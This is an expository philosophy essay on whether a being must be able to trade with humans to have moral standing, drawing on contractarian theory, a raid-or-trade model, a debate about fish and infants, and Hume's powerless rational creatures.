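# Trade, reciprocity and moral standing: whether a being must be able to trade with us before it counts

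## What it means to say that trade gives moral standing

A being has moral standing if how others treat it matters morally for its own sake, and not only because of the effects on someone else. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being this standing. One view is that people owe consideration to those they can trade with, because each side gains from dealing fairly with the other. A common objection is that a creature's inability to trade doesn't make it permissible to torture it. The disagreement matters most for those who have little or nothing to offer in return, such as fish, pet dogs, people with severe intellectual disabilities and people not yet born.

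Suppose someone kicks a neighbour's cat. The neighbour can complain because the cat is hers. If the cat has moral standing, there is a further reason against the kick, which would remain even if the cat had no owner and nobody saw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* likewise holds that a reason that comes from a being's standing exists for that being's own sake, and that good consequences for others cannot replace it. On one reading, Immanuel Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because the habit might spread to how they treat human beings, which is a reason not to kick the cat but does not give the cat moral standing.

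Trade is an exchange that both sides enter because each expects to gain from it, as when a gardener with too many tomatoes swaps some for a neighbour's eggs. To gain, in this sense, is to end up better off than if the other had stayed away. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger has therefore not traded with him, even though he would rather lose the wallet than be shot.

Reciprocity is broader than trade. It means returning good for good received or expected, and it doesn't require a price. If a neighbour waters a gardener's plants in July and the gardener feeds the neighbour's cat in August, they have reciprocated without striking a bargain. Reciprocity-based theories of morality make some or all duties depend on returns of this kind. If only some duties do, we could still owe others to a being that cannot reciprocate.

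Trade concerns single exchanges, while mutual advantage concerns rules. On the mutual advantage view, rules of justice bind people because everyone they bind does better with them than without them. Suppose four people share a kitchen. Each would most like the other three to wash up while he does not, but if all four act on that wish, the kitchen becomes unusable, so each does better under a rota that all of them keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* adds that, on theories of this type, a party must be able to contribute to the common product or at least threaten to upset it. Talk of trade tends to hide the second possibility, that a gang with nothing to sell can be included because it can make trouble.

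### Four claims about trade

"We should treat them decently, since we can trade with them" can mean several things, and listeners often hear another meaning that the speaker didn't intend.

- Sufficiency claim: If we can trade with a being, we owe it moral consideration.
- Necessity claim: If we cannot trade with a being, we owe it no moral consideration.
- Evidence claim: A being's ability to trade is only a sign that it has other traits, such as agency, and those traits are what matter.
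- Incentive claim: Trade gives the stronger side a selfish reason to behave well, whatever the weaker side's standing.

The sufficiency claim does not imply the necessity claim. A ticket is enough to get someone into a cinema, but the projectionist gets in without one. Getting from the first claim to the second requires adding that nothing else gives standing. This is a large addition because sentience (the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain) is an obvious rival. The two sides in the opening paragraph may therefore not disagree, and both can be right. Someone who says that people owe consideration to their trading partners asserts the sufficiency claim, while someone who answers that an inability to trade does not license torture denies the necessity claim.

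That does not make the sufficiency claim true. Companies trade, but few people think a company matters for its own sake, apart from its owners, staff and customers. A defender can answer that only the people behind the company really trade, since only they expect anything. This is a fair answer, but it relies on the evidence claim, because it implies that what counts is the presence of somebody with expectations, and that trade is only evidence of this.

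The evidence claim is the most modest of the four and probably the easiest to accept. A creature that trades must want things, look ahead a little and respond to what the other side does, so successful trade is decent evidence that it has a mind. A lack of trade is much weaker evidence that a creature has no mind, because a prisoner in solitary confinement trades with nobody and is still clearly an agent. So anyone who values trade as a sign of a mind should be willing to look for other signs when trade is missing.

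The incentive claim is about prudence. A farmer can keep his hens healthy because sick hens lay fewer eggs, and still believe that hens do not matter at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status mentions a similar argument about humans, from Joel Feinberg, that adults should treat infants tenderly because neglected infants may grow into people who mistreat them. True or not, this argument gives adults a self-interested reason to treat infants well, but leaves open whether the infants themselves matter.

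Some philosophers try to build morality out of that kind of reason, and the main theories differ over whether to do so. Contractarianism, which descends from Thomas Hobbes and whose best-known modern defender is David Gauthier, holds that moral rules are those that self-interested agents would agree on for mutual advantage. Contractualism, which descends from Kant, holds that moral rules must be justifiable to each person as an equal, whatever that person can offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* sets out T. M. Scanlon's version, in which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Both theories expect people to justify themselves to others, but the contractarian does so to get others to serve his interests, while the contractualist values being able to do so for its own sake. Subject-centred views, as Allen Buchanan named them,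 drop the agreement and base a being's claims on what it is or needs, not on what it contributes. One example is utilitarianism, which starts from the capacity for well-being and suffering. A pure contractarian is therefore under pressure to accept the necessity claim, or a similar claim that also admits the troublemakers. A contractualist can reject it for any person capable of reasoning, however poor or weak, though contractualism has its own difficulty with creatures that cannot reason. A subject-centred theorist whose test is sentience has no reason to accept it.

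Critics have objected that contractarians fail to derive morality from prudence. In Nicholas Southwood's version, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism, a contractarian who breaks the rules has reason to be annoyed at his own irrationality but not to feel guilty. The entry replies that Gauthier's theory includes some regard for others, since it forbids people to better their own position by worsening that of others. That reply helps Gauthier's theory but not the incentive claim on its own, which has no such constraint.

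### Who is able to trade, and with whom

"Can trade" can mean several things. A grocer already trades with her customers. People on an island that no ship has reached could trade, just as they are, if a ship arrived. A fish could trade only if it were a very different animal.

If only actual trade counted, the sufficiency claim would not give the islanders standing, and under the necessity claim a powerful country could strip its neighbours of standing by refusing to buy from them, which should not be possible. If "could trade" includes what a being could do with a different nature, almost anything qualifies, since even a stone could trade if it had a mind and a voice. The defensible reading is that a being can trade if it could do so with its present traits in different circumstances. Infants are hard to classify under this reading because they cannot trade with their present traits but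 need only time to develop the ability, so a theorist has to decide whether a future ability counts.

Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, argues that a demand for reciprocity properly limits duties only toward people who are unwilling to reciprocate, not toward those who are unable to. Someone who could do his part and refuses has failed to recognise others as equals. Being unable to contribute shows no disrespect, so it gives others no reason to withdraw in response. The slogan that people owe fairness to those who return it makes the two cases easy to confuse.

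A being may be able to trade with some moral agents but not others. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that a being has rights only if it has a capacity for reciprocal accommodation, meaning roughly that it and moral agents can adjust their behaviour to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status points out that a rat might lack this capacity toward most people but have it toward a devoted rat lover, who could then owe the rat something that the rest of humanity does not. The entry objects that moral standing should give a reason to every moral agent, including Martians. The same objection applies to the claim that we owe a being consideration because we can trade with it. Being able to trade with it may be a special tie, like the tie between business partners or between parent and child, and such ties create duties without settling whether the being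 matters to those outside them.

### Freedom from cruelty and fair terms

People who agree that they owe a being something may mean different things. They may mean that nobody may torture it or kill it for fun, or they may mean that it is owed fair terms, such as a fair price or a fair share of what the parties have produced together. In the encyclopedia's example, a farmer need not worry about dividing the feed fairly between his cows and his chickens, but he may still have a strong reason not to burn them.

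Lister argues that duties of fair shares can depend on reciprocity in a way that the duties not to torture and to rescue do not. The duty not to torture is absolute in the sense that its content does not depend on any comparison between the parties. Torture causes intense fear and suffering, which is bad whether or not the victim would have held back if the positions were reversed. People may not torture even a captured torturer for some small moral benefit. The duty to help someone who is starving or drowning, when helping requires little sacrifice, is similar. Fair shares, however, are comparative. Two people may both be comfortable while one has more than the other, and Lister thinks the possible wrong between them is a failure to recognise each other as equals in a joint enterprise. That recognition must be mutual, so it makes sense for the duty to depend on some assurance that the other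 side will do its part if it can.

Not everybody will accept the second half. Egalitarians who think undeserved inequality is bad in itself can reply that one-sided sharing still reduces it, so waiting for the other party to share as well looks like an excuse. But the first half is hard to reject, and it bears directly on trade. The necessity claim has some plausibility as a claim about fair terms, because it is difficult to say what a fair price would be for a creature that cannot buy or sell. It has very little plausibility as a claim about cruelty, since a theory of fair bargaining can be good without covering torture.

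### Trading against taking

The incentive claim is about what each side gains and loses, so it can be put into numbers. The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that a self-interested agent may act with the consent of the people he affects, which he called contract, or without it, which he called war. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) quote him in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* and complain that economists went on to study contract and neglected war. One exception is *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994), which models the choice between the two in relations between settlers and American Indians.

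In an invented case, a weaker party holds goods worth 10 to a stronger one. If the stronger party seizes them, it loses 4 in the fighting, so it gains 6 once, and all dealings between the two end. Trade would bring it 2 a year, so trade is better for it only if the trade lasts more than three years. If better weapons reduce its loss from fighting to 1, seizing the goods gains it 9, and trade must last more than four and a half years to be better.

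If both sides expect a trading relationship to last four years, and it would bring the stronger party 8 over that time, trading is better for that party than an attack that would gain it 6. If the stronger party then acquires a better gun that raises its gain from attacking to 9, the weaker party loses its protection on a pure mutual-advantage view. Yet nothing about the weaker party has changed. It owns the same goods, is as willing to trade as before, and would suffer just as much from an attack.

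The sums so far give a gain in four years' time the same weight as a gain today, and few people are that patient. Suppose the stronger party discounts the future at 10 per cent a year and trade pays at the end of each year. In the case with the better weapons, trade then becomes worth more only with the seventh payment, rather than the fifth. At a discount rate above one third, even an endless stream of 2 a year is worth less than the original 6.

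The stronger side also doesn't always know that it will win. In the simplest formula that Skaperdas and Vaidya use, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort in the fight. If the stronger party puts in 4 units of effort and the weaker puts in 1, the stronger wins four times in five. Its expected haul is 8, which leaves 4 after subtracting its effort, so a little over two years of trade would be worth as much. If the weaker party also puts in 4, the odds are even, the stronger party's expected profit from taking falls to 1, and half a year of trade matches it. The weaker party can therefore make itself safer by arming, which is an odd thing for moral standing to depend on.

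Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, add that the choice to raid depends on who pays for the fighting. A small group may collect the gains while a much larger population bears the costs, and the group will then want to raid even where the population as a whole would do better from trade. In the invented case, suppose taxpayers elsewhere cover 3 of the original cost of 4. The raiders then pay only 1 and make a profit of 9, just as they would with better weapons, although the total cost of the fighting is still 4.

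Trade can also continue while its terms get worse for the weaker party, so the stronger party's incentive not to rob its partner doesn't guarantee a fair price. Over a four-year relationship, the stronger party does better by trading than by seizing only if trade brings it more than 1.5 a year when it would lose 4 by fighting, or more than 2.25 a year when it would lose 1. The extra 0.75 a year comes out of the weaker party's share. This agrees with Skaperdas and Vaidya's more general result that, in models that include conflict, prices depend on relative power as well as on what people want and own. The same thing may have happened on a large scale. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992), a thesis on treaties between the United States and American Indians, concludes that the government used its superior military strength to push down the prices it paid for land.

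Brian Barry rejected justice as mutual advantage for a closely related reason. As Lister explains, Barry objected that when one side is much stronger, it can dominate the weaker side instead of cooperating, and if justice requires only mutual benefit, rules that look deeply unjust then count as just. Hume's imagined creatures are the extreme case, because they are too weak to make their resentment felt.

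Contractarians rule out force before the bargaining starts. The prudential reason given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry is that someone who agrees under threat of violence is no more secure than before, so the agreement is not secure either. This works as long as the weaker party can make trouble later. If it cannot, the stronger party loses little when the agreement fails, so the ban on force needs another justification. If contractarians justify the ban by an earlier moral rule, they admit that some morality does not come from agreement. Otherwise, they are left with the principle that John Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage".

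## Fish: whether a being must be able to deal with us before its pain counts

People catch, farm and feed trout, but a trout can't agree to terms or keep a promise. If the necessity claim is true, we owe trout no moral consideration. Biologists disagree about whether fish feel pain. If fish do, anyone who accepts the necessity claim has to say that this pain doesn't matter for its own sake.

In an online argument about vegetarian advertising, one commenter defended a view close to this. The commenter cared about humans, but used "human" to mean a potential friend rather than a member of a species. On this view, a being counts if it could in principle take part in human society. Most fish fail this test because their minds are too simple, while dolphins might pass. People also form relationships with dogs, cats and rats, but the commenter thought this was weak evidence that those animals count,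 since people get attached to virtual pets too.

The defender's main critic pointed out that many fish take part in societies of their own. When the defender doubted this, the critic explained that "society" here meant only a stable, cooperative group. *Prosocial and antisocial choices in a monogamous cichlid with biparental care* (Satoh, Bshary and colleagues, 2021) offers some experimental support for social behaviour of this modest kind in male convict cichlids, small fish that pair up and raise their young together. Each male could choose an option that fed only himself or one that also fed the fish in the next tank. Males favoured the generous option when the neighbour was their mate and the selfish one when it was a possible rival. When the neighbour was an unfamiliar female, the choice depended on whether the male's own mate was there. These findings make it harder to explain why only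 society with humans should count, though they don't make a cichlid a potential friend of a human being.

The critic then imagined an alien species that is intelligent and highly sociable, but so grating to humans that the two could never live together, and asked whether humans would be justified in torturing its members. The defender answered that if the aliens were intelligent enough, we could still trade with them, and that would be fine. The critic replied that even if we couldn't trade with them, it still wouldn't be OK to torture them.

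### What the torture reply refutes

The reply is a counterexample to the claim that a being must be able to trade with us before it counts. Suppose the aliens live forty light years away and want nothing that Earth produces, but a human probe can hurt them. We could not trade with them, but it would still be wrong to hurt them for amusement. Anyone who agrees must reject that claim, since one counterexample is enough to refute it.

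The claim that being able to trade is sufficient for moral standing is unaffected, and the defender's remark about trading with aliens, read literally, was an instance of it. The defender never said that we may torture beings that can't trade. But the aliens had already failed to qualify as potential friends, so trade seemed to be their only remaining protection, and the critic was right to ask what would happen without it.

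The reply about aliens does not by itself show that a fish's pain counts. The aliens are intelligent and sociable, and someone could think these traits protect them whether or not they can trade. That person could give up the claim that a being must be able to trade with us before it counts, and still see nothing wrong with eating trout. To extend the reply to fish, the critic needs a separate argument that the capacity to suffer is enough for a being to count. The reply also addresses only cruelty, not whether we owe such beings fair terms.

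The critic's second case was two human civilisations that each get along well internally, but whose customs make fruitful dealings between them impossible. The critic argued that this gives neither a right to oppress the other. The defender didn't think the case was analogous, because any human born in one civilisation could have grown up in the other. On this view, human minds have a basic unity that aliens and fish don't share with us.

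The critic replied that sentient beings also have something in common. If similar psychology is what matters, the defender has to explain why the similarity must be as close as it is among humans. A snob could require a closer match and care only about people of his own culture or temperament, while a vegetarian could accept a looser one and include everything that suffers. The defender draws the line between these, and pointing out that human minds are alike doesn't show that this is the right place to draw it.

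### Beings that could have taken part "in principle"

The friendship test includes the words "in principle" to cover humans who can't take part in society as they are, such as people in a coma or people too antisocial or inept to function among others. The defender explained the phrase by comparing possible worlds, or ways things could have gone. In worlds very much like ours, the person in the coma wakes up and goes back to work, but fish don't join human society even in worlds quite unlike ours.

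Comas are a good case for the defender. Someone in a deep coma probably feels nothing, so a theory based only on present pain has trouble explaining why anyone should look after him. A sentience theorist has to appeal to something else, such as the experiences the patient will have if he recovers or the wishes he had before the accident. The defender can say that the patient is still a potential friend.

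But the clause may also cover fish. The critic suggested that, in principle, we could fit a fish with a neural prosthesis that enabled it to socialise with humans. The defender doubted that most fish have complex enough minds for this, and would in any case be tempted to value the prosthesis rather than the fish. This second reply has some force, because if the prosthesis does all the communicating, it is not obvious that the fish is the one socialising.

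Another commenter supported the defender by comparing the fish with humans. Humans need a society to become sociable, but an adult who leaves it keeps the ability. A fish would lose the ability as soon as someone removed the device. The device is therefore part of what has the ability, while a person's upbringing only causes it.

In reply, the critic doubted that there is always a fact about where an animal ends and its prosthesis begins. One can imagine a series of fish, each with a slightly larger modification than the last, running from an ordinary trout to a trout that makes good company. Nothing in the series marks where a fish should go from no protection to full protection. This alone doesn't refute the friendship test, since some men are bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. The problem is that the defender's view gives full protection to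 fish just over the line and none to fish just short of it.

It is also hard to see why it should matter how close an animal is to being a possible friend. Two animals might suffer equally and never socialise with anyone, though a small operation would have made the first sociable and the second would have needed an enormous one. If closeness decides whether pain counts, torturing the first animal is a grave wrong, while torturing the second doesn't matter, even though they differ only in the size of an operation that neither will have. The critic called this kind of distinction arbitrary. The defender can reply that moral lines are often complicated, but that doesn't explain why this one should affect how much a burn matters.

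Another question in the discussion was what would follow if humans changed instead. If people became better at getting along with some species, then on the friendship test its members would apparently begin to matter, although nothing about them had changed. Some duties do begin this way. A traveller who learns Portuguese can now make promises to a Brazilian and then has to keep them, but his pain already counted before she learned the language.

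### Infants and the argument from marginal cases

Babies can't trade or hold up their end of a friendship. The critic argued that, on the defender's view, the only reason not to torture a baby is that we picture it as someone who could later be a friend, a colleague or a customer. To show that this is the wrong reason, the critic imagined someone who grew up in isolation and was never told that babies belong to the human species. She meets a baby and knows everything about its body and mind except that babies tend to turn into sociable adults. She already has plenty of reason not to torture it. Learning this last fact may give her further reasons, perhaps better ones.

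A defender could object that an act can be wrong because of something the person doesn't know. A child who leaves a poisonous mushroom alone because it's ugly has done the right thing, even though the danger comes from the poison. Similarly, the baby's future might make it wrong to hurt the baby, even if the woman knows nothing about that future. But the critic also gives the example of babies with a congenital disease that is certain to kill them before they can take part in anything. These babies have no such future, and torturing one of them is no more acceptable than torturing a healthy one. The defender then has to appeal to possible worlds in which the baby was healthy, and so has to explain again why nearness matters.

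If the dying baby's pain matters because of what the baby is like now, the pain of an animal with a similar mind should matter too. Philosophers call the general form of this reasoning the argument from marginal cases, or the argument from species overlap. It is aimed at people who believe that all humans and no other animals have moral standing. They need a trait that explains the difference. Peter Singer, in *Animal Liberation* (1975), argues that any trait all humans share is also found in other animals. The ability to feel pain is one such trait. The ability to solve complex mathematical problems is unique to humans, but many humans lack it.

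Daniel Dombrowski traces the argument to Porphyry, who wrote a treatise against eating animals in the third century. In the eighteenth century, the Danish philosopher Laurids Smith used it against the claim that animals have no rights because they don't understand rights and duties. He reasoned that children and mentally ill people would then have no rights either.

The ability to trade is no better than mathematical ability as a test of whether a being's pain counts. Trout can't trade, but neither can newborn babies or people with advanced dementia. Some contractarians reply, at least for people with severe disabilities, that an agreement can cover those who take no part in making it.

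The argument rules out giving a baby full protection and a trout none on the ground that the trout can't deal with us, since the baby can't either. It doesn't show that the trout matters as much as the baby. The baby may have further claims because of its future or its family, and a richer mind may be capable of worse suffering. The argument also shows only an inconsistency, which someone could resolve by denying that babies have standing, although hardly anyone is willing to do that.

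Tibor Machan objected that we classify things by what is normal for their kind. A broken chair is no good for sitting on, but it's still a chair. Humans in general are moral agents, so it makes sense to treat a human in a coma as having the rights that go with agency. David Graham takes this to mean that an individual's moral status depends on what is normal for its species. James Rachels replied that, on this principle, a chimpanzee that somehow learned to read and write should not go to university, because reading isn't normal for chimpanzees. Similarly, a trout that somehow learned to bargain would gain no moral standing, which is a problem for anyone who thinks moral standing depends on the ability to bargain.

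Roderick Long's version concerns a human being reduced to the mental level of a cow. He says that something is wrong with her but not with the cow. She lacks the agency she should have, so someone else can act for her. This may explain why she should have a guardian and the cow shouldn't, but it doesn't explain why the cow's pain should count for nothing, since a cow can be in pain without lacking anything that cows normally have.

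Christopher Grau questions the search for a trait that gives a being moral standing. Those who favour rationality or consciousness must say why that trait matters, and he suspects that people value it partly because most humans have it. If so, simply being human might be just as good a basis. Grau is right that explanations have to stop somewhere, but the capacity to feel pain explains more than species membership does, because it has an obvious bearing on whether we may cause pain. His view also doesn't support the claim that a being must be able to trade with us before it counts, because it protects every human who can't trade.

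### Rules of thumb and the evidence of intuition

Counterexamples didn't worry the defender much, because the friendship test was a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes fails. The defender was suspicious of anyone who claimed to have a moral rule that never went wrong in strange cases. Experiments can settle scientific disputes but not moral ones, so on this view our intuitions are all we have to go on. The defender's intuitions favoured humans in comas but not fish. If an attempt to explain those intuitions had a bad implication, the defender saw that as a problem for the explanation, not the intuitions.

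This defence is better than it may sound, because people who reject a theory for permitting the torture of infants also rely on intuition. They can't fairly use intuition against the friendship test and then ignore the intuition of somebody who reports feeling nothing for fish.

The critic answered that the test almost always gives the intuitively wrong answer, and that where it gives the right one, as with ordinary human suffering, there are other good reasons for the same answer. The defender replied, "Your intuition, not mine." The critic then suggested that people can be mistaken about what they feel, and offered to send videos of animals in torment. The videos seem a reasonable test of the defender's intuition, because someone who has only thought about fish in the abstract doesn't yet know how they would react to seeing one suffocate on a deck.

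They also disagreed about simplicity. The defender thought that human values are complicated, which makes a rule as neat as "everything that feels pain has moral value" suspicious. The critic agreed that values are complicated, but didn't see why this should favour the more complicated rule. A more detailed rule can be wrong in more ways. Weather forecasters, for example, can sensibly start with a simple model of a complex storm and add detail when the observations call for it.

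The appeals to rules of thumb and to intuition both create problems for the defender. If the friendship test is unreliable in unusual cases, it is a poor guide to beings whose minds are very unlike ours, such as fish. If intuition is the only evidence, a person who is horrified by the sight of a suffocating fish has some evidence that its pain matters. The defender may not share her reaction, but the necessity claim implies that she is mistaken, and a different reaction is not enough to show that.

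### Care without collaboration

The critic's most constructive proposal was that people have more than one kind of moral relationship. Friendship, alliance and collaboration need partners who can respond in fairly sophisticated ways. Caregiving is partly independent of these and requires quite different abilities of the recipient. Intuitions about fairness, authority and reciprocity may make sense only for beings rather like adult humans, while intuitions about suffering extend further. If so, it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody owes a chicken anything because it fails the standards of collaboration.

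The defender called this a good point and promised to think about it, but didn't say they had changed their mind. The concession still matters because the proposal doesn't require the defender to give up their intuitions about friendship. A person can believe that we owe loyalty and a fair share only to potential friends, and still accept that people shouldn't make a fish suffer for fun.

But if caregiving protected only beings that actually have a carer, a pet goldfish would have standing and a wild trout wouldn't. Protection would then depend on human attention, much as it depended on human trade. It is better to say that a being can receive care if things can go well or badly for it. On that view, though, its capacity for well-being gives it standing, and caregiving is one way of responding to that capacity.

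A third commenter worried about the consequences of the critic's view that standing comes in degrees, so that a chicken could matter, but less than a person. The critic had imagined a human caste whose members all had permanently infant-like minds, and thought that a graded scale would spare us from giving them either full standing or none. The commenter argued that if standing can vary between species, it might also vary between people, according to intelligence, strength, wealth or beauty. Aristotle had thought along similar lines when he held that some humans were natural slaves. The commenter accepted that excluding some people altogether had led to abominations, including the Holocaust, but added that ranking those who were included had also produced lasting injustice, such as feudalism.

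The commenter suggested instead that every human or relevantly human-like being has full moral value, and that other beings have lesser forms of it that depend on their relation to the first group. This avoids ranking people, but it makes the fish's standing depend on something outside the fish. It also leaves open what makes a being relevantly human-like, which was the original question.

The critic replied that suffering matters to some extent in itself, whether or not the sufferer can socialise. This only partly answers the worry, because the rest of a being's standing could still vary. A fuller answer would be that the same amount of pain counts the same whoever feels it. A professor's toothache is no more important than a labourer's, and intelligence matters only where it affects what someone stands to lose. A person can lose plans for the next ten years and a trout probably can't, so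 there may be more reason to save the person. This approach ranks losses rather than people, but it is harder to apply to killing than to pain, because some humans also have fewer plans to lose.

### How morality arose and what justifies it

Evolution may have given people sympathy because it helped them cooperate with one another, and their sympathy for animals such as fish may be a side effect. The critic was willing to grant this history but denied that it makes the sympathy illegitimate. People stop fearing ghosts when they learn that there are none, because the fear depends on a false belief. To discredit sympathy for fish in the same way, someone would have to show that it also depends on a false belief, for example by showing that fish can't suffer.

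Singer makes a more general version of this point in *Practical Ethics* (first published in 1979). He starts from a view that Glaucon puts forward in Plato's *Republic*, that people agreed to refrain from injustice because they lost more by suffering it than they gained by inflicting it. Singer points out that animals fall outside such an agreement because they can't return restraint. A shark is as likely to eat a surfer who has always been kind to animals as one who spends his Sundays shooting at them.

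He then distinguishes how ethical judgments arose from what justifies them. He says a tacit bargain is a somewhat plausible explanation of how ethics began, but he doubts it happened that way, because other social mammals also have rules of a sort. Even if ethics did begin with a bargain, that wouldn't settle how far it should extend now. The first people to count may only have wanted to keep track of the members of their tribe, with no idea that counting would lead to calculus. Moral reasoning may likewise have begun with self-interest and then led people to conclusions that self-interest would not support.

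The distinction doesn't refute contractarianism, because Gauthier's claim is about what gives people reason to follow moral rules now and doesn't depend on any particular account of prehistory. Neither does the view of Peter Carruthers, a contractualist who denies that animals have standing of their own. Singer separately objects that views that base justification on self-interest exclude many humans as well as animals. Infants can't reciprocate either, and the people who shipped enslaved Africans to America had no self-interested reason to treat them better.

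The distinction does rule out the argument that morality grew out of cooperation and therefore covers only those who can cooperate. That argument would exclude many humans as well as fish. If sympathy first evolved to help small groups of people work together, concern for a stranger on another continent is also a side effect, since our distant ancestors could never have met or traded with such a person.

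## Hume's powerless rational creatures

Trout can't reason well enough to bargain, but the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined creatures that can reason and still can't defend themselves. In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he supposes that they live among us and are so weak in body and mind that they can't resist anything we do. However badly we treated them, they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment.

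Hume concludes that the laws of humanity would bind us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that justice would not restrain us, and they could have no rights or property against us. They would have to immediately hand over anything we wanted, and would keep the rest only as long as we let them.

The creatures Hume describes could still trade. Suppose one of them weaves baskets and wants salt. A human who wants a basket could offer salt for it, and both would gain, but he could also just take the basket. On Hume's view, then, being able to trade doesn't bring a creature under the protection of justice unless it can also make trouble when someone robs it. We would owe the basket maker gentle usage whether or not it made baskets.

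### The circumstances of justice

By "justice" Hume mainly means respect for property and promises. He calls it an artificial virtue because he thinks the rules of property, promising and allegiance to government grow out of social life (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *David Hume*). Kindness is a natural virtue, which people can feel without such rules. Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, calls this idea of justice narrow, but adds that Hume sees property rules as the start of a larger system that also protects people from each other's violence.

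Hume argues that public usefulness is the only origin of justice and the only basis of its merit. To defend this claim, he imagines changing one feature of human life at a time and asks whether rules of property would still be useful.

If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother to call an apple theirs, since anyone who lost one could reach for another. Hume thinks people already treat air this way. He adds that in a country with plenty of land and very little water, people might own the water and leave the land in common.

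Hume next imagines people who have the same needs as we do but are perfectly generous, each caring as much about everyone else as about himself. A farmer would have no reason to mark the edge of his field, or to ask for a promise from a neighbour who already wanted to help. Families come close to this. Some religious enthusiasts have tried to hold all goods in common, but they went back to private property when selfishness returned.

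At the other extreme, a society may be so short of necessities that most of its members will die however hard they work. Hume thinks the strict laws of justice then give way to self-preservation. After a shipwreck, a man may grab whatever will keep him afloat without asking who owns it. A good man who finds himself among ruffians, far from any law, may arm himself with whatever sword or shield he can seize.

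Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce, but work can produce more of them. People are partial to themselves and their friends, but they can learn that they benefit from fair rules. John Rawls later called such conditions the circumstances of justice. According to Pack and Schliesser's *Smith's Humean Criticism of Hume's Account of the Origin of Justice* (2006), Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) listed three of them: limited generosity, scarcity and the ease with which goods pass from one person to another. Hume's example of the powerless creatures adds another condition, a degree of equality, which the *Treatise* had not mentioned.

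Thomas Reid, another Scottish philosopher, went through these cases one by one in 1788. In *Is justice natural or artificial?*, he says the first case shows only that people could live without property, not that they may ignore property where it exists. Hume suggests that nobody would call it a crime if starving people divided the available bread equally by force during a famine, and he takes this to show that justice has lapsed. Reid answers that justice requires the equal division, and that anyone who survives on another person's grain should pay for it when he can, like a debtor who has gone bankrupt through no fault of his own.

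Hume and Reid agree about who should get the bread, but their disagreement over whether to call this justice matters beyond cases of scarcity. If Reid is right, extreme scarcity changes what justice requires without suspending it, and the same could be true of extreme inequality. A person who has become very strong might then have different, and perhaps heavier, duties of justice to the weak.

### Whose usefulness counts

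Hume's argument about the creatures can be set out in five steps.

1. Rules of justice bind people only where keeping them is useful to the public.
2. They are useful because people who take from one another provoke resistance and disorder.
3. The creatures can't resist or retaliate, so taking from them causes no disorder.
4. Keeping the rules toward them would therefore be useless.
5. So the rules don't bind us toward them, and they have no property that we must respect.

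The problem with step 4 is that it doesn't say to whom the rules would be useless. Reid pointed out that the creatures would find it very useful to be treated justly. Nobody loses anything without property when apples are unlimited, but a creature loses its basket when a human takes it. Hume counts both as cases where justice has no use, although in the second it is useless only to the human.

Hume could answer that the creatures don't belong to the public whose good matters, because our dealings with them are not a society, which requires some equality between its members. But then their interests are excluded because they are weak, and a critic wants to know why weakness should have that effect. Reid concluded that Hume, like Hobbes, had made right depend on power, and he took this as strong evidence against the theory.

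It's also doubtful that the strong would have no use for such rules. Later in the same section, Hume says that people should be secure in whatever they produce, because this encourages them to work. In an invented case, one of the creatures grows 10 sacks of beans a year if it can be sure of keeping 6, but only 3 if it expects to lose them all. A master who takes 4 of the 10 sacks does better than one who takes all 3. But once the 10 sacks are harvested, he can gain another 6 by taking everything, and the creature knows this, so it will grow the larger crop only if something binds him to leave it the 6.

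So by Hume's own test, a rule protecting the creature's share would have some use, even though the creature can't fight. Hume might reply that the master can order it to work harder. That may work for digging, but it takes a lot of labour if someone has to watch over every row of beans. The protection is still weak, because it lasts only while the creature can grow something worth having, and it does nothing for a creature that is old or ill.

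Recent critics have made a complaint close to Reid's. Brian Barry, who objected to mutual advantage because a much stronger side can dominate instead of cooperating, reads Hume as a mutual advantage theorist. Martha Nussbaum reads him the same way in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Limongi reports her objection that theories of justice as cooperation between equals leave out animals, people with disabilities and nations without resources. Nussbaum counts Hume's theory among these even though he doesn't base justice on a contract.

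Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, disagrees with both critics and argues that Hume does not make mutual advantage part of his account of when justice applies. Limongi also thinks the critics' account is incomplete. In her reading, self-interest first leads people to set up rules of property, but they go on to value the rules because they value living in society. By contrast, the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf ranks Hume among the greatest theorists of justice as mutual advantage, as Sugden, an economist in the same tradition, notes.

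Hope and Limongi have a good case for most of *Of Justice*, because Hume keeps returning to the public good, not private gain, but their case is much weaker for the creatures. Hume denies them justice because "no inconvenience ever results" from using such great power over them, and he can only mean inconvenience to those who hold the power. A theory that gave real weight to the public interest would need to account for the creature's basket. David Gauthier's modern theory, which explicitly bases justice on mutual advantage, has similar trouble with people who can't contribute.

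### Animals, American Indians and women

Hume next compares his invented species with three real groups. He says that animals are plainly in the same situation with regard to us. He leaves it to others to decide how far animals can reason, although he had argued in the *Treatise* that they do. Whether they reason makes little difference here, because reason wasn't enough to secure justice for the invented creatures.

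Animals don't fit Hume's description exactly, since a bull can gore a farmer and a rat will bite the hand that picks it up. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, follows Arthur Kuflik in suggesting that Hume means effective resistance. Cattle can't resist in that sense, because they can't make farmers change the terms on which they're kept.

Hume says that the great superiority of "civilized Europeans" over "barbarous Indians" tempted Europeans to imagine that American Indians were in the same position as the powerless creatures, and made them throw off every restraint of justice "and even of humanity". Like many of his contemporaries, he takes European superiority for granted. But since he says Europeans were tempted to imagine this, he seems to think they exaggerated their power. He also seems to think they were cruel, and that no amount of power would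 have excused it.

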